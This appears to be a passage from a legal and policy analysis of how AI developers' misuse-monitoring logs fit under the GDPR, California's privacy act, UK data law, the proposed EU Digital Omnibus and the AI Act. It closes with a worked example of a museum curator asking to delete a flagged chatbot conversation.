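This is good evidence that a zero-retention setting can fail, but it does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic breaks its promises to direct customers. McDaniel does not name the lab in the summary of the results, and describes the three breached companies only as AI providers. The privacy settings bound only the first company in the chain, so a router could have kept its promise and still passed the prompt to a lab that had never made one. The two-thirds figure is for a single lab, so it cannot be used as a failure rate for the industry. McDaniel also works for GitGuardian, which sells tools that keep secrets out of prompts,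 though its advice not to paste passwords into a chatbot is still sensible.

The stolen keys also point to a risk in the two new systems. Both put the log in the customer's cloud account, where a thief who steals the right credentials might be able to read it. Separate encryption keys help only if those credentials do not also let the thief use the keys.

A customer could test for leaks by planting secrets in its own prompts to OpenAI or Anthropic. If someone used one, the customer would know it had leaked, but if nobody did, a log might still contain an unread copy. Remote attestation is a stronger check because it lets a customer verify which software is running on a provider's computers. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, recommends technical guarantees of this kind. The talk also presents appeals, incidents and software updates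 as challenges. Updates are difficult because the provider may need to replace the software soon after the customer has verified it, to stop a new attack.

### Whether a central log is still necessary

The GDPR's necessity test depends on whether less intrusive means are available, and the two systems may qualify. In June 2026 Anthropic could argue that it had to choose between discarding every prompt and storing them all. By September it was promoting a third option, which it called "the best of both worlds". Anthropic would now find it difficult to defend a compulsory central log for customers who can use that option.

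The developer would need evidence to argue that monitoring with customer-held logs is less effective, particularly against dishonest customers. It could stage the same 200 attacks against both kinds of monitoring, including some in which the customer's own security manager is the attacker. If monitoring with the central log detected 180 attacks and monitoring with customer-held logs detected 176, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the central log would look unnecessary. If monitoring with customer-held logs detected only 120, the developer would have a strong case for keeping the central log.

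OpenAI's method of selecting records raises the separate question of whether anyone needs to store every conversation. Suppose an attacker splits a job into six requests that all look harmless, so the classifier refers none of them, and the sampling rule selects 5% of such requests. The chance that the system stores at least two of the six, the minimum for a comparison, is 1 − 0.95⁶ − 6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵, or about 3%. A selective log is therefore a poor tool against an attacker whose requests never look suspicious. It could work well if most attackers send at least a few suspicious requests, and the developers have the data to find out how many do.

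Customer-held logs are also less intrusive only for some people. A patient whose records appear in a hospital's prompts is better off if those records stay with hospital staff, who already have a duty of confidentiality. But a nurse who used the hospital's account to ask about her own depression may prefer that a stranger at Anthropic see the log, since her employer can affect her career. An employer that adopts either system should let only a few security staff open the log, and only to investigate an alert.

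For consumers and small firms, the more realistic alternative is a log that the developer stores but only software can read, at least until a classifier flags something. OpenAI already does much of this for businesses under Private Retention, which makes it harder to argue that its staff need access to other users' unflagged chats. OpenAI might reply that the design is expensive or does not yet work for hundreds of millions of users, and a regulator should take that seriously if OpenAI provides figures.

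Developers could object that this reasoning punishes a company for inventing a better system, because the invention becomes evidence that its older logs are unnecessary. The objection has some merit, but the necessity test depends on what a company could reasonably do, and competitors can read about the invention too. A regulator could give the inventor time to extend the system to more customers and ask competitors why they have not built one.

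## Statutes and codes that write in a security exception

Under the GDPR, a developer must argue for each log that its security purpose outweighs a user's wish to have her data deleted. Legislators in California and the UK have settled part of that argument in advance by writing security or crime prevention into their privacy laws. The EU is debating a change to the GDPR that would affect objections to AI processing, and its AI Act already has rules on logs.

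| Text | Operative words | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act, section 1798.105(d)(2) | Use for "security and integrity" that is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" | In force in this form since January 2023 |
| UK GDPR, Article 6(1)(ea), added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "necessary for the purposes of a recognised legitimate interest" | In force since 5 February 2026 |
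| EU Digital Omnibus, Article 88c (88bis in the Council's text) | In the Commission's version, an "unconditional right to object" | A proposal, on which Parliament has no position yet |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6), and its code of practice | Logs for "at least six months"; "privacy-preserving logging" | Log duties postponed; duties on general-purpose models in force since August 2025 |

### California's exception for security and integrity

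Californians can ask a business to delete personal information it has collected from them. One exception lets the business keep information to "help to ensure security and integrity", to the extent that the use is "reasonably necessary and proportionate for those purposes" (*Sec. 5. Consumers’ Right to Delete Personal Information*, reproduced by the law firm Greenberg Traurig).

The act defines "security and integrity" broadly to cover detecting security incidents, resisting malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal actions, helping to prosecute the people responsible, and ensuring people's physical safety. Physical safety matters most for AI misuse. A request for help with a nerve agent plainly concerns physical safety, but the GDPR's recitals on fraud and network security hardly cover it. California also accepts helping prosecutors as a reason to keep data, whereas the EU's Court of Justice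 told Meta that a company normally has no legitimate interest in keeping data for that purpose.

The security exception is not a general permission, because the data use must be necessary and proportionate. California's regulations on data use direct businesses to consider the minimum information they need, the possible harm to consumers and any extra safeguards. These factors cover most of Europe's legitimate-interest test. A developer that stores every chat for two years because one might matter would have trouble justifying this in California as well as in Europe, although no California court or regulator appears to have ruled on a chatbot's misuse-monitoring log.

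California law lets a chatbot user stop a business from selling her information or sharing it for targeted advertising, and limit its use of sensitive information such as health data. The right to limit sensitive data has a security exception, with the same condition. A security exception to the right to stop sales is hardly necessary, because a developer that keeps a log for its own investigators is not selling it. Neither right lets her refuse to have the developer train its own models on her chats. If a company offers Californians a training opt-out, it is making its own promise, which can be enforced under consumer protection law.

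California law protects business customers less than the GDPR does. The state's regulations allow a company that handles data for another business to use that data to protect against malicious or illegal activity "even if this Business Purpose is not specified in the written contract". Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a developer that did this on its own initiative would risk becoming a controller. A zero-retention promise still binds the developer in California, but only as a contract, so a customer who wants that protection has to read the contract's misuse exception carefully.

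### The UK's recognised legitimate interests

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a seventh legal basis to it, the recognised legitimate interest. The law firm Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026) dates the change to 5 February 2026 and the final guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator, to 23 March.

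A company can use the new basis only if its purpose meets one of five conditions in an annex to the law. Four cover national security and defence, emergencies, safeguarding vulnerable people, and requests from public bodies that need data for their tasks. The fifth covers processing necessary for "detecting, investigating or preventing crime", or for catching and prosecuting offenders. If a condition applies, the company does not have to balance its interest against the user's, as A&O Shearman's *New and updated UK guidance on recognised legitimate interest* explains.

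In its final guidelines, the EDPB wrote that under EU law the balancing of interests depends in principle on the specific circumstances of the processing. British legislators instead decided in advance that preventing crime outweighs the interests of the person concerned, for any crime and any private company.

They did not remove the necessity test. APSCo's *ICO* (2026), a summary by a trade body for recruiters, notes that organisations must still show that the processing is necessary and meet their transparency and accountability duties. In *South Lanarkshire Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court treated a measure as unnecessary if a less intrusive one would achieve the same aim. A developer that keeps all prompts for 30 days to prevent crime would still have to explain why keeping them for seven days, or keeping only flagged chats, would not be enough.

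The user also keeps her right to object, and using it brings back the weighing of interests that the Act removed at the start. This helps only users who know about the log and take the trouble to object, and many never read the privacy notice.

Campaigners such as the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, opposed the new basis while the bill was in Parliament. They objected to the loss of the balancing test and to ministers' power to add conditions by regulation. For misuse logs, the first objection is more serious. A company that relies on the crime condition doesn't have to record how its log affects the innocent people in it, so it may lack the written assessment that a regulator often asks for first after a complaint. The government replied that organisations hesitated over urgent disclosures because they feared getting the balance wrong. That is a good reason to help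 a charity that urgently needs to report a child at risk, but a developer designing a permanent log has weeks to do an assessment.

The ICO's consultation on the guidance may not have tested this objection much. According to its *Consultation on our draft recognised legitimate interest guidance*, 40 of the 57 responses came from organisations and none came from anyone who identified as an academic or researcher.

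Some misuse also falls outside the crime condition. Using a chatbot to write insulting poems about a colleague, for example, may break the developer's rules without breaking the law. The developer then needs to rely on ordinary legitimate interest, which requires the balancing test. It may be simpler to use that basis for the whole log, and A&O Shearman notes that the ICO does not require organisations to switch.

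UK law gives developers more room to use sensitive data than EU law does. A schedule to the Data Protection Act 2018 permits the use of health and other sensitive data to prevent or detect unlawful acts, if asking for consent would defeat the purpose and the use is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. A developer could argue that this provision covers its logs, though a log of ordinary conversations may not meet the conditions.

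### The Digital Omnibus and the right to object

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its Article 88c would amend the GDPR to say that a company may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the safeguards, which include data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object. The company would still have to meet the necessity requirement and the balancing test.

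The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on 10 February 2026 (Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026)). They thought the article unnecessary because the EDPB had already accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that, if legislators kept the article, they wanted it to refer explicitly to the three-step test. They also asked that companies tell people about the unconditional right to object, where possible before processing begins (datenschutz notizen's *Digital Omnibus Part 2*).

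In *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), the think tank CERRE instead welcomed the article for removing legal uncertainty that had held back European AI. Both sides were thinking mainly of training, and hardly anyone seems to have asked how the article would affect safety logs.

National governments rejected the new article in a compromise text of 15 April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But a text of 21 May brought back legitimate interest for AI (Tar and Newman (2026), *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*). The governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU (2026), *Digital rulebook*).

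Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Before the vote, Estonia had argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology, while Germany had pressed to exempt some companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR entirely. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that members of the European Parliament had tabled more than 1,500 amendments and that Parliament planned to settle its position in February 2027, which it must do before the final negotiations can start.

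The Council's version replaces the unconditional right to object with the existing, qualified one in Article 21. The privacy group noyb called this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It argued that the reference to Article 21 adds nothing, because that article applies anyway, and that companies' interests would now automatically prevail. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the text differently on both points, arguing that the balancing test survives because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), and that the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

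If Cornelißen is right, the second point would be a small gain for users. At present nobody can object to processing that rests on a contract or a legal obligation. But the company could still refuse an objection on compelling grounds, and a legal duty to keep the data would normally count as one.

noyb is right that "in the context of AI" is a very broad phrase, and developers would surely cite it when they defended a misuse-monitoring log. It would not help them much, though. They can already rely on legitimate interest for such a log, and their difficulties lie in proving necessity and in the sensitive data that conversations contain. The Council's exception for sensitive data covers only data that end up in training material incidentally, and a company that finds such data must delete them if it can. A misuse log collects people's accounts of their illnesses every day, which is hard to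 call incidental.

The drafters wrote a clearer permission for bias detection, so they could have written one for misuse detection too. CERRE lists among the package's gains a new Article 4a in its AI part, which allows companies to use data to detect and reduce bias in all AI systems, under a strict necessity requirement. No similar article covers misuse detection.

### Would an unconditional right reach misuse logs?

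Read literally, the Commission's version would probably apply to misuse monitoring, because it covers the operation of an AI system as well as its development, and developers treat such monitoring as part of operating a model safely. A person who had used a chatbot to prepare an attack could then object, and the developer would have to stop using that person's chats, however strong its reasons for using them.

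A developer could argue that it keeps the log under the ordinary rule on legitimate interest and does not need Article 88c. This is a reasonable argument, because the other safeguards in the Commission's draft mostly concern training, such as minimising data when choosing sources and preventing a model from revealing what it has memorised. But a user could reply that the right applies to all processing of the kind the article describes, and that a company cannot avoid a safeguard by leaving the article out of its privacy notice. The draft gives courts little guidance on which reading is correct.

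An absolute right to object makes much more sense for training than for logs. Training is hard to undo, so people need a simple way to refuse beforehand. The developer can delete a log at any time, and can review the objection alongside the flagged chat before deciding. If Parliament brings the unconditional right back in February, it should limit the right to training and leave security logs under Article 21.

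### The AI Act's rules on logs

The AI Act gives different duties to the companies that build AI and the businesses that use it, and its log rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness:

- The company that puts a high-risk system on the market must design it to record events automatically. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months and monitor how the system performs after sale.
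- The business that uses the system must watch how it works, tell the supplier about risks, and keep the logs under its own control for at least six months.
- The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning one capable enough to cause large-scale harm, must assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents. The Act sets no period for which it must keep users' prompts.

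A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone could misuse it, so the six-month rule does not cover most of the logs that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval of the changes in June, and Cornelißen writes that the new deadlines have been in force since July.

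Even where the six-month rule applies, it gives a developer little support for keeping transcripts. The logs are meant to show when a system malfunctions or harms people, and the time, the software version and the result are often enough for that. For some facial recognition systems, the Act lists what to record, and the only input data on the list is the data that led to a match. If data protection law sets a different period, that period applies instead of the six months.

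The rule is also compatible with zero data retention. Suppose a firm in Gdańsk uses a model under a zero-retention contract to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to a supermarket chain. The firm must build logging into the tool, and the firm and the supermarket each keep the logs they control. The model's developer has no logs of the rankings and does not need any.

Developers of the most capable models usually show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed it. Signatories monitor their models after release under the code's safety and security chapter, which lists "privacy-preserving logging" of inputs and outputs as one example method. Other examples include user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of public forums and known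 malware, none of which requires storing everyone's chats. The code does set a retention period of at least five years for signatories' documentation of serious incidents.

The Act's duty to reduce systemic risk does not seem to create a legal obligation to keep logs. A developer might argue that it does, because users have no right to object to logging that the law requires. But the duty does not mention prompts, and a company that can choose among several methods cannot easily claim that the law compelled it to choose the most intrusive one. The code is voluntary, so it creates no legal obligation either. The duty and the code do strengthen the developer's case that it has a legitimate interest in monitoring, and the words "privacy-preserving" favour designs like the customer-held logs that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer.

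No law adopted in 2026 in the EU, the UK or the United States, and no public commitment by those governments, appears to require developers of general chatbots to keep usage logs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it sets no retention period for chats. The reporting rule gives developers a reason, but not a duty, to keep some evidence, because an incident is harder to describe once everything has been deleted.

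### A museum curator and a gas shell

Suppose Ines, a museum curator, asks a chatbot how First World War gas shells worked. A classifier flags the chat for chemical weapons content, and the developer emails her a warning. She asks the developer to delete the chat and the flag.

| Text | Before anyone has reviewed the flag | After a reviewer has cleared the chat |
|---|---|---|
| California's act | The developer may refuse to delete the chat if it needs it for security | It must delete the chat unless another exception applies |
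| UK rules | It may keep the chat to prevent crime, but she can object | It must erase the chat |
| Omnibus, Commission's version | It must stop using the chat once she objects, if the article covers logs | The same |
| Omnibus, Council's version | It must stop unless it shows compelling grounds | It has no such grounds and must erase the chat |
| AI Act and code | No rule on her request, so the GDPR decides | The same |

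If Ines lives in Sacramento, the developer must explain why it refused to delete the flagged chat, delete her other chats unless an exception covers them too, and use the flagged chat only for the purpose that justified keeping it. Once a reviewer has cleared the chat, the security exception no longer covers it. But the same section of the statute lets a business keep information to "identify and repair errors that impair existing intended functionality". A false flag is an error of that kind, so the developer could argue that it may keep the chat to fix its classifier. That argument should fail for the copy linked to her account, because engineers can correct the classifier using the question and the right label, without knowing who asked.

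The flag itself is harder for Ines to remove in California, because the right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and the developer produced the classification score. She would do better to use her separate right to have inaccurate information corrected, which does not have that limit. If the developer still refuses, she can complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general, but the act does not let her sue over the refusal.

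If the curator lives in Leeds, the developer can cite the crime condition while the flag is unresolved, since developing a chemical weapon is a serious offence. British law also lets the developer refuse erasure to the extent that erasing the data would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. Neither argument holds after the reviewer's decision. Deleting her question about a museum exhibit would not prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. The developer must delete the score too, because it is personal data whether or not she supplied it.

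The user in Lyon gets much the same result under the current GDPR as under the Council's version of the omnibus. The Commission's version could have given her a faster result, but the same letter would also have worked for a man who wanted to fill a shell and drop it from a drone. The AI Act would not help either of them or the developer, because a question to a general chatbot does not create a high-risk log.

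The differences in the middle column of the table need not matter much in practice. A business has 45 days to answer a deletion request in California and normally one month in the UK and the EU, and a reviewer can read one chat in a few minutes. If a developer sends every disputed flag to a reviewer when the request arrives, it will seldom have to defend keeping a chat that nobody has checked.
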